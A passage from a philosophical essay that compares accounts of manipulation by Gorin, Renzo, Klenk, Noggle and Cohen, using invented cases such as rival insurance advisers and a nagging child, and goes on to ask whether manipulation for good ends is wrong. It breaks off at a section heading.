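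Dowding and Oprea propose a "hypothetical disclosure test" for measuring how manipulative an influence is. We can apply a test of this kind to each case by asking what would change if the influencer revealed what he or she was doing. Lucinda would probably not warm to Carlos, and Green would lose many votes. The woman in Trust Me would stop trusting the man, but she would still have good reason to follow any advice she had checked herself. Gorin's claim that even her good choices are partly products of manipulation is harder to accept than his claim about her trust.

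### Gorin on what moves the influencer

In a 2018 chapter quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gorin defines manipulation as "a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons". An influence tracks reasons if a change in the reasons would change the influence. In his draft, Gorin illustrates this with someone who realises halfway through an argument that it is unsound. An honest persuader will typically stop, even if the listener has noticed nothing, because he wants her to be convinced for the right reasons. A manipulator has no such motive to stop while the argument is working.

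The draft describes three ways influence can fail to track reasons. In one, which Gorin calls unreasonable manipulation, the influencer does not believe the target has good reason to do what the influencer wants. Iago, for example, knows that Othello has no reason to kill Desdemona.

In non-paternalistic reasonable manipulation, the influencer believes that the target has good reason to act, but this does not motivate him, except perhaps as a means to something else. The man in Trust Me gives a woman good advice only to win her trust, so that she will believe a lie. If he learned that she was gullible enough to believe the lie anyway, or too sceptical ever to believe it, he would lose his motive for advising her well. Gorin says that targets in this position do what they have reason to do only by "normative luck".

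In paternalistic manipulation, the influencer wants the target to do something because there is good reason for her to do it, but he uses a method unconnected with that reason. Gorin mentions a doctor who, for her patient's benefit, frames a statistic about a procedure, and someone who makes a person sad because they behave sensibly when sad. The doctor's aim tracks reasons, since she would change her approach if she found that the procedure was bad for the patient, but her method doesn't, because the frame would work equally well for a bad procedure.

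On this account, the fault may lie in the influencer's motives or method, and the target may still be responding well to good reasons.

### Renzo on the target's response

On Renzo's definition, manipulating people involves "intentionally interfering with their efforts to adequately respond to their reasons for action" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The manipulator must want them either to fail to do what they have reason to do or to do it for the wrong reason. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo 2021) gives an example of each. Someone might play on a colleague's insecurity to make him oppose anti-discrimination policies at work, or she might persuade him to support them, but only as a way to impress the boss.

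The target of manipulation has to do some reasoning of his own. Hitting people on the head or drugging them also stops them from responding to reasons, but Renzo does not count this as manipulation. Tom Sawyer's friends, by contrast, decide for themselves to paint a fence because Tom has pretended to enjoy it.

Three of Renzo's cases show why the definition also needs an intention. In the first, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but misleading evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. In the second, odd lighting creates an optical illusion that misleads her. In the third, Al tells her about the bomb because he sincerely and reasonably believes there is one. Bianca forms the same false belief with the same care each time, but Al manipulates her only in the first case, where he knows that Clint is innocent.

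Renzo's definition treats Green differently than Gorin's does. Voters who accept sound arguments for correct policies are responding well to the reasons in those arguments, so Green does not manipulate them by making the arguments. But if the voters' opposition to her emissions policies gives them a reason to reject her, Green may be interfering with their response to that reason by hiding how much the issue matters to her. Klenk's politician does not seem to be a manipulator on this definition, provided she keeps her promises.

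Renzo limits his account to cases in which the manipulator distorts how people see their reasons. He sets aside cases in which the manipulator changes the circumstances, as when an army uses civilians as human shields, or implants new values, as when recruiters brainwash child soldiers. He doubts that all three are forms of the same thing.

### Klenk on the choice of method

On Klenk's indifference account, a manipulator chooses a method because it works and not because it reveals reasons to the target. The manipulator doesn't have to want the target's reasoning to go wrong. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulation to bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense. A bullshitter does not care whether what he says is true, whereas a liar intends to communicate something false.

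Klenk explains that a method reveals reasons if it makes people more likely to do what the reasons support because they recognise those reasons. An argument can do this, and so can a picture or a display of emotion.

Klenk considers a view close to Gorin's, on which manipulators do not care whether their targets have good reason to make the change they want. He rejects it because it would count too much innocent influence as manipulation. A marketer who puts up a poster about the real benefits of a new medicine need not care about the aims of everyone who walks past. Klenk thinks people seem manipulative when they care about the outcome and not the process, but not when they care only about the process.

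He also states the account more formally, as two conditions that an influencer must meet to avoid manipulating someone:

- If the method had not revealed reasons to the target, the influencer would have chosen a different method.
- The method that the influencer chooses does reveal reasons to the target.

These conditions do not fit the basic idea well. A teacher who tries hard to explain something but only confuses the student fails the second condition, so she counts as a manipulator although she cares a great deal about revealing reasons. The first condition is too easy to meet. A politician speaking to experts would drop an unsound argument simply because they would see through it, so she would meet the condition without caring whether her audience understood its reasons.

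Klenk raises a related problem by imagining that the only way to influence the perfectly logical Mr Spock is to send him written proofs, which always reveal reasons to him. Klenk thinks it should still be possible to manipulate Spock, and he adds the second condition to allow for this. But anyone who sends Spock a proof also meets that condition. The informal version of the account works better here because it makes manipulation depend on why the influencer chose the proof. This focus on motive brings Klenk closer to Gorin than the contrast between process and outcome suggests.

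In the 2022 chapter, Klenk distinguishes acting manipulatively from being manipulated. If Desdemona had been unfaithful, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it. Klenk defines manipulated behaviour as behaviour explained by an injustice. This definition is moralised, because applying it requires first deciding whether someone has suffered an injustice. His account of manipulative action is not moralised in this way.

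### Two advisers and ten customers

An invented example shows what tracking adds to a true argument. Ten people ask about a health insurance policy that costs less than the one they have and covers all the common treatments. It excludes a condition that three of them have, so it suits only the other seven. The small print is too obscure for the customers to tell whether the exclusion applies to them, but an adviser who reads their files can tell.

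Leila reads the files and recommends the policy only to the seven people it suits. Hugo earns a commission on each sale and recommends it to all ten people. Both say that the policy costs less and covers the common treatments, which is true for everyone. The seven hear the same argument from Hugo as they would from Leila.

A customer who knows only that the policy suits seven people in ten should begin with a probability of 0.7 that it suits her. How far a recommendation should change this depends on how likely the adviser was to make it in either case:

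probability that it suits her, given the recommendation = (probability of the recommendation if it suits her × 0.7) ÷ overall probability of the recommendation

| Adviser | People who hear the recommendation | Calculation | Probability of a good fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | All 10, of whom 7 are suited | (1 × 0.7) ÷ 1 | 0.7 |
| Leila | 7, all of them suited | (1 × 0.7) ÷ 0.7 | 1 |

Hugo's recommendation doesn't change the probability, because he would have made it anyway. Leila's raises it to 1. Tracking can also be partial. If an adviser recommended the policy to the seven and to one of the other three, the probability would be 0.875.

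Gorin's account implies that Hugo manipulates all ten customers if he deliberately ignores whether the policy suits them. Klenk's account implies the same if Hugo does not care whether his argument helps them see what they have reason to do. Renzo's definition gives a narrower result. If Hugo hopes the three will overlook the exclusion, he is trying to interfere with their response to a reason, but he does not seem to interfere with the seven, who buy a suitable policy because it is cheaper and covers what they need. If he never opens the files, he may not intend to interfere with anyone, although three people still buy the wrong policy.

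Leila's motives do not affect the numbers. Suppose she is careful only because a regulator fines advisers for unsuitable sales. Her recommendation still raises the probability to 1. But she considers her customers' good reasons for buying only to avoid fines, so by the standard in Gorin's draft she is manipulating them. This is hard to believe, because they get exactly what they rely on her for. The example therefore supports a definition that requires non-manipulative influence to vary with the reasons, whatever makes it do so, over one that also requires a good motive.

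This is awkward for Trust Me, where the man's advice tracks reasons very well for two months because bad advice would spoil his plan. Only the lie he is preparing fails to track reasons, and he never tells it. If he manipulates the woman, he does so by getting her to rely on his word on the one occasion when it will not be reliable.

### Which reasons count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that these accounts are difficult to evaluate until their defenders say which reasons they mean. The insurance example avoids this problem by assuming that everyone agrees about what suits a customer. Green and her voters disagree about emissions. If the relevant reasons are the voters' own, the voters have a reason to reject her, which she hides from them. If the relevant reasons are the ones that actually exist, and her emissions policies are wise, the voters have even more reason to elect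 her than they realise.

Each choice has a drawback, as it did for the view that manipulation subverts reason. If the standard is the target's own reasons, the definition leaves out James, who argued his cousin into suicide. If it is the reasons there really are, observers must first settle what those are. Gorin's draft uses the reasons that the influencer believes the target has. An honest person can apply that standard to her own conduct, but like Noggle's standard, it has trouble with Werner's Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal state when they serve him.

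Klenk requires the method to help people do what the reasons support and recognise those reasons. In one of his examples, Kelly wants Bart to vote for Joe Biden, and Klenk supposes that there is ample evidence in Biden's favour. But Bart trusts only sources that favour Donald Trump, so Kelly appeals to Bart's love of donkeys, the symbol of Biden's party, and Bart changes his mind. Bart has done what the evidence supports without recognising any of it, so on Klenk's account this seems to be manipulation if Kelly chose the method only because it would work. Klenk is unsure whether Kelly manipulated Bart.

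A more modest reply is that the relevant reasons depend on what the target is relying on the influencer for. Insurance customers, for example, rely on an adviser to tell them what meets their needs, not what would be best for society. This reply settles many practical cases without a general theory of reasons, but it does not help with Bart, who was not relying on Kelly for anything.

### Lawyers and salespeople

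If manipulators are people who would argue the same way whatever the truth was, many professionals seem to qualify. A defence lawyer asks for an acquittal whether or not she thinks her client is innocent. A car salesman praises the make he sells, and would praise a rival make if he changed jobs. Both may say only true things and argue well.

A non-moralised definition can accept this result, because it does not imply that the lawyer is doing anything wrong. Parmer (2024), in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, reads the philosopher Sophie Gibert as arguing that manipulation is not wrong by default, and replies that her supposed counterexamples come from legal advocacy, negotiation and games. Calling a lawyer's careful summary of the evidence manipulation still seems odd, and a definition that does so needs to explain why.

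The example of the two advisers suggests an explanation. The lawyer's request for an acquittal is like Hugo's recommendation, because she would have made it anyway. But the jurors know this, so they do not treat the request as evidence. They rely on her arguments, which they can assess for themselves and which the prosecutor will attack. Car buyers also know that the salesman wants to sell them something, but they may not know that he earns more on one model than another, and nobody is there to argue the other side. So he has more opportunity than the lawyer to pass off his interest as advice.

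The lawyer has a further defence on Klenk's account. Even if she does not care what the verdict is, she may refuse to use an argument that would only confuse the jury. She would then care about the process but not the outcome, and Klenk does not regard that as manipulative. A lawyer who would use any argument that worked does not have this defence, even when her best argument happens to be sound.

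If Klenk's marketer would have put up a misleading poster had it sold more medicine, she is in the same position as his politician, who argues well for protecting an environment she does not care about. Passers-by who see a truthful poster cannot tell whether the marketer would have put up a misleading one.

### Bad motives and good methods

Critics may object that this approach treats a bad motive as a bad method. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone a fair price because honesty is good for business. His motive earns him no moral credit, but he is not cheating anyone. Green's motive may likewise reflect badly on her without making her use of a good argument manipulative.

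Gorin's example of the person who notices a flaw in his own argument suggests a reply. A willingness to carry on regardless affects what people hear over many conversations. Hugo's indifference leads to three unsuitable sales. His seven other customers were lucky to get a true belief from him, like people who look at a stopped clock when it happens to show the right time.

This reply is weaker when people can check an argument for themselves. A student who follows every step of a proof is not right by luck, even if the man who showed it to her only wanted to impress her and would gladly have used a false one. She no longer depends on him, just as a customer of Hugo's no longer depends on Hugo after getting an independent expert to read the exclusions.

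Green's voters can judge for themselves whether the popular policies she argues for are good ideas, so her arguments are doubtful examples of manipulation, whatever her motive. But voters depend on her to tell them what she will do as president. Hiding how much emissions matter to her is therefore a much better example, though the trickery account and Renzo's definition could also explain it.

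## Whether one definition can cover both lying and nagging

Unlike Candidate Green, who hides an aim from her voters, a nagging child hides nothing. Two simpler, invented cases show how little such tactics seem to have in common.

Nadia has a job offer in another city. Her husband, Victor, doesn't want to move, so he tells her that a friend at the company expects layoffs within a year. He has made this up. He also says cheerfully that he will support whatever she decides. Nadia cares about job security, so she thinks it over and turns the offer down.

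In another household, a boy asks his father for a new phone every evening for three weeks. The father thinks the old phone is good enough, and nothing his son says changes his mind. In the end he buys the new one because he can't face another argument.

Most people would call both cases manipulation. But Nadia reasons well from a false belief and does what she thinks best, while the father believes nothing false and does what he thinks he shouldn't. The trickery account explains her case, and the pressure account explains his.

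### Joining the accounts with "or"

A disjunctive definition counts an influence as manipulation if it is either trickery or pressure. Rudinow's definition has roughly this form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names several later philosophers who followed him. Such a definition covers both Victor and the boy but doesn't explain why one word applies to both.

Lying and nagging may share no feature that explains why both count as manipulation. The word "jade" covers two different minerals that look alike, and "manipulation" might similarly cover two unrelated kinds of influence. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers should accept this conclusion only reluctantly, after looking in good faith for something the two kinds share.

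A definition of this form gives no guidance about whether a third item belongs on the list, which is one reason to keep looking. Cohen describes someone in a queue for a photocopier who asks to go first "because I have to make some copies". According to research he cites, this works as well as a real reason, such as being in a hurry. It gives nobody a reason to step aside, since everyone in the queue has copies to make. But the sentence is true, and the request involves hardly any pressure, so anyone who thinks it manipulative has to lengthen the list, and then needs a reason for adding this item and not, say, bribery.

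Another approach is to treat manipulation as a mixture. Sapir Handelman places it in a space bounded by rational persuasion, outright lying and coercion, and adds a dimension for how much control the influencer has. Cohen objects that this doesn't specify which mixtures count as manipulation, or even what it means to mix them, given that persuasion provides information and deception conceals it.

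In "The Problem with Manipulation" (2003), Patricia Greenspan wrote that cases of manipulation "seem to have a foot in both" coercion and deception. She discusses a class that, like Skinner's students, conditions its professor to move. The class withholds approving looks while he stands in his favourite corner, which involves an implicit threat because he loses the students' attention if he stays there. He also doesn't know that they planned this, which makes the threat more effective, since blank faces are easier to ignore when one knows that people are putting them on.

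If manipulation required both elements, neither Victor nor the boy would be manipulating anyone, because Victor puts no pressure on Nadia and the boy doesn't deceive his father. The encyclopedia makes the same objection, using the examples of peer pressure that involves no false belief and misdirection that involves no pressure.

Greenspan gives examples of this kind herself. In some faculty meetings, everyone is expected to announce their vote before the secret ballot, which makes dissent harder although nobody hides anything. She also writes that she is trying to identify what is objectionable about manipulation, not to spell out its conditions. She thinks it is objectionable because it sets unfair terms of social exchange. The pure cases therefore refute the mixture as a definition, but they don't refute her thesis.

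### The Mistake Account

Greenspan remarks that the professor makes a mistake about how serious the threat is. In his 2025 book, Noggle defines all manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the target's mental states or processes.

The first part of the theory incorporates the trickery account. Nadia's mistake is a false belief, while other targets mistakenly feel an unfitting emotion or attend to something irrelevant. The person who steps aside at the photocopier mistakes an empty reason for a real one, so the theory covers that case without a longer list.

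The second part covers pressure through akrasia, or weakness of will, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The father still thinks he ought to refuse, but he buys the phone. All his beliefs may be true, and his mistake is the choice itself.

Noggle argued in a 2020 paper, which Cohen quotes at length, that manipulative pressure succeeds only when the target "mistakenly chooses the lesser good". An influencer can make it sensible for someone to comply by offering a large enough reward or making refusal unpleasant enough. On Noggle's account, manipulative pressure does neither. The incentive is "non-optimalizing", meaning that it doesn't make compliance the best option, or the unpleasantness is too mild to be coercive.

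Suppose the father judges that refusing to buy the phone is worth 10 if his son leaves him alone, and that buying it is worth 4.

| What the son does | Value of refusing | Value of buying | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 4 | Refuse |
| Offers to do chores worth 7 to his father | 10 | 11 | Buy |
| Offers to do chores worth 2 to his father | 10 | 6 | Refuse |
| Nags, at a cost of 2 to his father | 8 | 4 | Refuse |
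| Nags, at a cost of 7 to his father | 3 | 4 | Buy |

If the chores are worth 7, the father gets a good bargain. If the nagging makes him only 2 worse off, refusing is still twice as good as buying, so giving in is a mistake. People make such mistakes because the relief is immediate and the drawbacks come later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Michael Cholbi's suggestion that repeated demands can also wear down people's resistance until they form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

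In the 2020 paper, Noggle described manipulation as an attempt to influence people by getting them to make a mistake, but the book defines it by how the influence operates. If the boy nags his mother too and she calmly refuses, this may still count as manipulation under the paper's wording, but under the book's he seems only to have tried to manipulate her.

### When peace and quiet is worth the price

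In the last row of the table, which is the difficult case, the nagging is so unpleasant that the father is right to buy the phone. He isn't acting against his own judgement, so the Mistake Account implies that his son has not manipulated him.

Calling the boy's pressure coercion would not help, because the father still has a reasonable alternative. Refusing is worth 3 and buying is worth 4, so refusing is only slightly worse. His case falls between pressure that works only through weakness of will and pressure that leaves no reasonable alternative.

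Noggle could accept that this is not manipulation. That would have an advantage, because the pressure account had trouble excluding strikes and road charges. An employer who settles because the strike is costing more than the pay rise would makes no mistake, and neither does a motorist who takes the bus to avoid the charge. The father in the last row is in much the same position as the employer.

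This definition implies, oddly, that the boy manipulates his father if he nags a little but not if he makes the house unbearable. The result is less odd on a non-moralised definition, which doesn't rank acts by how bad they are. For example, a robber with a gun isn't a manipulator, though he is worse than most manipulators. Even so, many people would call the boy manipulative in both cases, because he uses the same tactic for the same purpose.

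Noggle could also call this situational manipulation, as in the case of the admitting officer. But situational manipulation doesn't have to cause a mistake, so if it is manipulation in the same sense, the definition still needs two alternatives joined by "or".

Some philosophers look for the common feature in the influencer instead. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess, a tendency to influence other people too much or in the wrong ways. Victor and the boy both show this tendency, but according to the encyclopedia, so do people who coerce others and people who keep offering sound arguments to someone who has asked them to stop.

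Klenk's indifference account also covers both cases. Victor and the boy choose their methods because those methods work, not because they reveal reasons, and this is true of the boy however much peace is worth to his father. But striking workers also choose their method because it works, so the account seems to count them as manipulators. The Mistake Account excludes the strike, but it also excludes the boy's nagging when his father is wise to give in.

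### Cohen's objections

Cohen thinks that people often manipulate others without causing them to make any mistake. He uses Barnhill's example of a camping trip, in which the reluctant partner sees exactly what is happening and sensibly decides not to disappoint the children. This partner is under pressure but isn't weak-willed, like the father who wisely buys the phone.

Another case is harder to dismiss as a change in the target's situation. A man hesitates between two options, although one is clearly better by his own standards and he would end up choosing it anyway. A friend worries that he will miss his chance, so she rushes and prods him until he shouts that he'll take it. Cohen considers this manipulation by pressure, but the man has chosen the option he thinks is best.

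One possible reply is that Noggle's definition mentions mistakes in mental processes as well as in mental states. The man makes the right choice, but he makes it to stop the prodding and not because of the option's merits, which could count as a mistake in how he decides. But this reply requires giving up the simpler claim that pressure works through akrasia, because a person who does what he judges best is not akratic.

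Cohen's "salami technique" involves neither pressure nor a faulty state of mind. Gabby is choosing between A and D and doesn't mind which she gets. Daphne would benefit greatly from D. She persuades Gabby to choose B, which leads naturally to C, and later gives her good arguments for moving on to D. Gabby never reasons badly, and D was always acceptable to her. Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated Gabby by carrying out a plan Gabby knew nothing about.

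This verdict is open to doubt. If Gabby would not have minded hearing about the plan, Daphne seems to be persuading a friend one step at a time. If Gabby would have minded, she probably had a false impression of why Daphne was advising her, and Noggle can identify that impression as the mistake.

Cohen also disputes Noggle's remark that a psychologist who conditions a patient's desires to fit the patient's beliefs is practising therapy, not manipulation. Freud described how patients in psychoanalysis transfer childhood feelings about a parent to the therapist. As Cohen presents it, the therapist covertly invites this love to uncover what the patient is hiding. He thinks this is plainly manipulative even if it helps the patient live as she thinks she should. On his view, an influence can be manipulative because of how it works, even if its result is good.

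Other objections concern the size of the pressure. Noggle says that targets of manipulative pressure respond out of proportion to the incentive. Cohen replies that two incentives can be equally strong and differ in whether they seem manipulative. In some settings, an offer of money seems straightforward and an offer of sex seems manipulative, although between some sexual partners the reverse could be true. He adds that giving in to pressure is not always a mistake, even when the response is disproportionate. Sensible people have some doubt about their own judgement and sometimes trust others who can't explain themselves at that moment, so a healthy person can be swayed to a degree.

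Cohen also argues that some influence causes faulty states of mind without being manipulation. In a 2018 paper, Noggle argued that putting healthy food at eye level tricks customers, because it draws attention to something irrelevant to the choice. Cohen answers that there is nothing substandard about a customer with a short lunch break who takes the salad in front of him. He also points out that Noggle is inconsistent in doubting that wearing a smart suit to an interview is manipulation, since interviewers who are impressed by the suit fall short of ideal reasoning at least as much as this customer does.

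Noggle could call both cases manipulation, or neither. He could also appeal to what people expect, since interviewers allow for a candidate's suit. That would move him closer to Cohen, who thinks the relevant standards come from countless conventions about how people may influence each other, and that no definition can capture them.

In the March 2026 revision of his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Noggle cites Cohen's discussion of pressure and writes that it remains to be seen whether the claim about akrasia will prove convincing. The cases suggest that this claim is the less secure half of the theory. The idea of a mistake covers both Nadia and the father who gives in against his better judgement, but to cover everyone who gives in to pressure, the theory would need either a second sense of "manipulation" or a looser sense of "mistake".

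### A cluster of features

Cohen, in a chapter on the anatomy of manipulation, treats it as a cluster concept rather than trying to repair the definition. This means that a set of features guides how people apply the word, but none of the features is necessary. Different cases have different combinations, as members of a family may share a nose or a chin without all having any one trait. The more of the features a case has, the closer it is to a typical example.

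Felicia Ackerman made a similar case against definition in 1995, arguing that "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". The word's use is connected with deceptiveness, pressure, shrewdness, playing on non-rational impulses, interference with rational deliberation and being unethical, but none of these is necessary or sufficient for manipulation. Her list is partly moralised because it includes being unethical. Cohen wants a purely descriptive concept, and wrongness is not among his ten features.

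The table below gives illustrative ratings of Victor and the boy on those features. The father is the one who gives in against his better judgement.

| Cohen's feature | Victor's lie | The boy's nagging |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of intention | Strong: he feeds Nadia whatever will produce the right decision | Strong: he repeats the request whatever his father answers |
| Intensity of intention | Strong | Strong |
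| Getting into the target's head | Strong: he knows what she worries about | Some: he knows his father hates arguments |
| Exploiting psychological vulnerability | Some: he uses her trust | Strong: he uses his father's limited patience |
| Bypassing or subverting rational control | Some: she reasons well from a false belief | Strong: his father acts against his own judgement |
| Non-transparency | Strong | None |
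| Effect on the target | Strong: she loses a job she might have taken | Some: his father pays for a phone |
| Influence for the influencer's sake | Strong | Strong |
| Making the target a pawn in a grand plan | Some: her decision serves an aim she doesn't know about | None |
| Low baseline expectation of influence | Strong: she expects honest news from her husband | None: parents expect children to ask for things |

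On these ratings, the lie strongly shows seven features and the nagging five. If peace is worth giving in for, the father decides sensibly, so the rating for rational control falls to "none" while the others can stay the same. The nagging is then still manipulation, but a less typical example. This fits people's hesitation about the case better than the Mistake Account, which implies that the nagging is clearly not manipulation. The theory also explains why Cohen denies that Smith manipulated the passer-by when he snapped "No clue!" Smith was not transparent and acted for his own convenience, but he showed few of the other features.

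However, adding up the ratings would misrepresent the theory, because Cohen thinks perception determines which combinations qualify as manipulation. In *Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor*, Cohen (2025) argues that ordinary influence nearly always mixes argument with tone, timing and other non-argumentative means. As these vary, an act passes a threshold and people begin to see it as manipulation. According to Cohen, they see one person operating another like a machine, a metaphor he calls "mechanification". The metaphor fits both cases, since Victor gives Nadia the input that will produce the output he wants, and the boy keeps pressing the same button.

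The metaphor lets Cohen answer the question that the disjunctive definition left open, but it also makes his theory look more like a definition. In *Manipulation and Respect for Persons*, Cohen (2025) calls treating others as if they were machines the "essence" of manipulation. If every manipulative act fits the metaphor and no other act does, fitting it is a necessary and sufficient condition for manipulation. Cohen can reply that nobody can state in advance which acts will fit, but this leaves him little to say to someone who sees the boy as only a persistent child. The account may also be circular, because to "manipulate" a machine already means to handle or operate it.

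Cohen accepts that people will disagree about particular examples. His theory is meant to explain these disagreements, but it can't settle them. If a definition gets a case wrong, critics can use that case to object to it, whereas a cluster theorist can accommodate an awkward case by calling it untypical.

### The 2026 exchange

The two books appeared within months of each other in 2025. In July of that year, a symposium in Munich devoted a day each to the theories of Noggle, Cohen and Klenk, and its organisers wrote that no consensus had formed. The *Journal of Practical Ethics* then arranged a written debate between Noggle and Cohen. According to its editors, Gabriel De Marco and Ben Davies, each author introduces his view and responds to the other's, and four others will comment in a later issue. The journal's *Forthcoming Articles & Letters* (2026) describes Noggle's opening article as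 discussing the main elements of the Mistake Account. Cohen's concerns the moral status of manipulation.

In his encyclopedia entry, Noggle calls Cohen's book by far the most sophisticated defence of the view that manipulation has no definition. His main reservation is about how broadly Cohen uses the term "manipulation". Cohen applies it even to calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation goes smoothly. Noggle allows that the concept may be fuzzy enough that this use is neither incoherent nor clearly incorrect, but he thinks it misses part of what people typically mean by the word, because they usually use it partly to criticise.

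Cohen can still explain why the word "manipulation" is usually an insult, since people commonly resent many of the features he identifies, such as exploiting a vulnerability or making someone a pawn.

### Doing without a definition

Other writers think much of the practical work does not require a definition. In a 2022 chapter on online manipulation, Barnhill recommends identifying the "specific feature(s) of the influence that sparks the charge of manipulation" and then asking whether that kind of influence is a problem. Sophie Gibert likewise argues that philosophers can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it.

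Sunstein describes a social media platform whose AI learns which videos each user is most likely to click on and builds a personal feed to maximise engagement. On Barnhill's approach, a critic can object that the feed keeps users watching longer than they want to, or that users don't know what it is designed to do, without having to show that it is manipulation. Each objection needs its own evidence, and the platform can't answer either by disputing what "manipulation" means.

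The approach also works for Victor and the boy. Nadia can complain that her husband lied to her, and the father that his son ignored his answer twenty times. Neither complaint becomes stronger if lying and nagging belong to the same category.

The word "manipulation" is harder to avoid when a rule contains it. If manipulation invalidates a patient's consent, a hospital has to know which influences count. It could replace the word with a list of forbidden tactics, but someone would have to decide whether a new tactic was similar enough to those on the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the ordinary concept. He thinks an approximate one is enough for a legal right against manipulation, provided it picks out the forms that governments ought to regulate. Choosing those forms requires judging which kinds of influence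 are bad enough to restrict, so a lawmaker who follows this advice can't postpone the moral question until after defining manipulation.

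## Whether manipulating someone for good ends is wrong

Anyone who wants to restrict manipulation has to decide what to say about people who manipulate others for good reasons. Four cases from the literature, with some details added, show how much the answers differ.

- A bomber: the police have caught a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city. An FBI interrogator tells her, falsely, that her accomplice has already confessed. She sees no further point in silence and reveals the bomb's location.
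- A depressed patient: a severely depressed woman cannot bring herself to accept a treatment that she would choose if she were well. Her doctor quotes the survival rate, not the death rate, because he knows this will get her to accept it.
- An abusive partner: Tonya has thought carefully and left a man who beat her, but now she is tempted to go back. Her friend Irving exaggerates how much this would hurt her sister, and Tonya stays away out of guilt.
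- A nervous guest: a host sees that a guest is too anxious to talk. She laughs at his first joke more warmly than it deserves and turns the conversation to a subject he knows well. He relaxes and enjoys the evening.

The bomber and the abusive partner come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the patient from Gorin, and the guest from Cohen's remarks on calming people's insecurities. Most people would probably approve of all four acts. The table shows what each view of manipulation's moral status implies if they are right to approve.

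| View of manipulation | Bomber | Depressed patient | Abusive partner | Nervous guest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong by definition | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation |
| Always pro tanto wrong | Wrong in one respect, but outweighed | Wrong in one respect, but outweighed | Wrong in one respect, but outweighed | Slightly wrong in one respect, but outweighed |
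| Presumptively wrong | Outweighed, or not wrong at all | Probably not wrong at all | Probably outweighed | Not wrong at all |
| Not even typically bad | Any wrong lies in the lie | Perhaps nothing wrong | Any wrong lies in the exaggeration or the guilt | Good |

### What a moralised definition has to deny

If manipulation is wrong by definition, no justified act can be manipulation. Someone who accepts this moralised definition must say either that the interrogator acts wrongly or that he does not manipulate the bomber. Few people would accept the first answer when a city is at risk, and it resembles Kant's notorious view that lying is always wrong.

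The second answer makes manipulation depend on facts unrelated to how the influence works. Suppose another interrogator tells the same lie to a dissident, who then reveals where her friends are hiding from a brutal government. Both women form the same false belief and give up for the same reason. According to the moralised definition, only the dissident's interrogator manipulates anyone, so a witness to both conversations could not tell which was manipulation without knowing what the police would do next.

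The moralised definition also conflicts with how people ordinarily justify manipulation. If Tonya finds out what Irving did, she may tell him that he manipulated her. He would probably reply that he did, but only because he was afraid for her life. Under the moralised definition, he should say that he did not manipulate her, because he was right to do what he did. That sounds like an evasion. Tonya is complaining about something that happened, but under this definition she has no word for it until they agree on whether it was justified.

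A milder moralised definition makes manipulation pro tanto wrong. This allows the interrogator and Irving to be justified manipulators, but it still excludes the host, unless her warmth is wrong in some respect. *On Leaving Well Enough Alone*, a workshop draft about well-meant manipulation, uses the word in roughly this way. It compares "manipulative" to "kind", a word that both describes and evaluates, and notes that "benign manipulation" sounds odd. The draft also admits that if the word picks out attempts at influence that go too far, a very satisfying analysis of it may not be possible. Wood wanted moral argument to start from facts about what someone did, but saying that an attempt went "too far" already evaluates it.

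### Outweighed or defeated

A non-moralised definition lets all four acts count as manipulation and leaves open whether they are wrong. We can test whether manipulation is pro tanto wrong in a given case by imagining that an honest method would have worked equally well. If Irving could have kept Tonya away by showing her what she wrote in her diary on the day she left, it seems he should have done that. This suggests that his guilt trip was wrong in one respect, even if he was right to use it when nothing else would work.

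The host's case is different. Suppose she could have calmed her guest just as well by explaining that nobody at the table was judging him. It is hard to see why she would have had any moral reason to prefer that, and it might have embarrassed him. But if manipulation is always pro tanto wrong, she did have such a reason, however weak.

Marcia Baron's 2014 chapter on the moral status of manipulation defends a view on which manipulation is presumed to be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this kind of view, some situations defeat the presumption, and the manipulation is then not wrong in any respect. A play that works on its audience's emotions and a feint in sport might be examples. Where nothing defeats the presumption, the manipulation is pro tanto wrong (wrong in at least one respect), but a good enough purpose can still outweigh the wrong.

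This view must explain what defeats the presumption. In the case of the depressed patient, Gorin gives two reasons why the doctor does nothing wrong in any respect: the patient is not responding well enough to reasons, and she has good reason, from her own point of view, to make the choice. Tonya meets the second condition, since she decided to leave. Whether she meets the first depends on how strong the temptation is. If she can still listen to a friend, Irving should talk to her. If she is so frightened or lonely that talking is useless, her case is closer to the patient's.

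The bomber can reason, so only what she has done could defeat the presumption against manipulating her. Sophie Gibert discusses a similar case, in which a negotiator gets a hostage taker to surrender by playing on his fragile masculinity. She thinks this does not wrong him at all, and points out that nobody owes him an apology afterwards. Parmer replies that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, yet locking people up is wrong by default. In Parmer's view, the hostage taker has forfeited his right not to be manipulated, just as he has forfeited his right to go free.

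Gibert asks why a hostage taker should forfeit the right not to have his reasoning made worse, rather than a right more closely connected with the crime, such as the right to carry on with his immediate plans. Parmer answers that one could ask the same about prison, which also does much more than stop the crime. The answer works, but it supports Baron's view more than the view that manipulation is always pro tanto wrong. If the hostage taker no longer has the right, manipulating him does not infringe it, so there is no wrong for the good end to outweigh.

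Social convention may explain the guest's case. Parmer argues that people who take part in games and negotiations thereby accept some manipulation, much as boxers accept punches. Dinner guests similarly expect hosts to laugh at their jokes. At least three things can therefore defeat the presumption: incapacity, forfeiture and convention. These exceptions don't show that manipulation needs no justification. Cutting people open needs justification too, even though it is not wrong to operate on a consenting patient, or on an unconscious one in an emergency.

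### Cohen on tact

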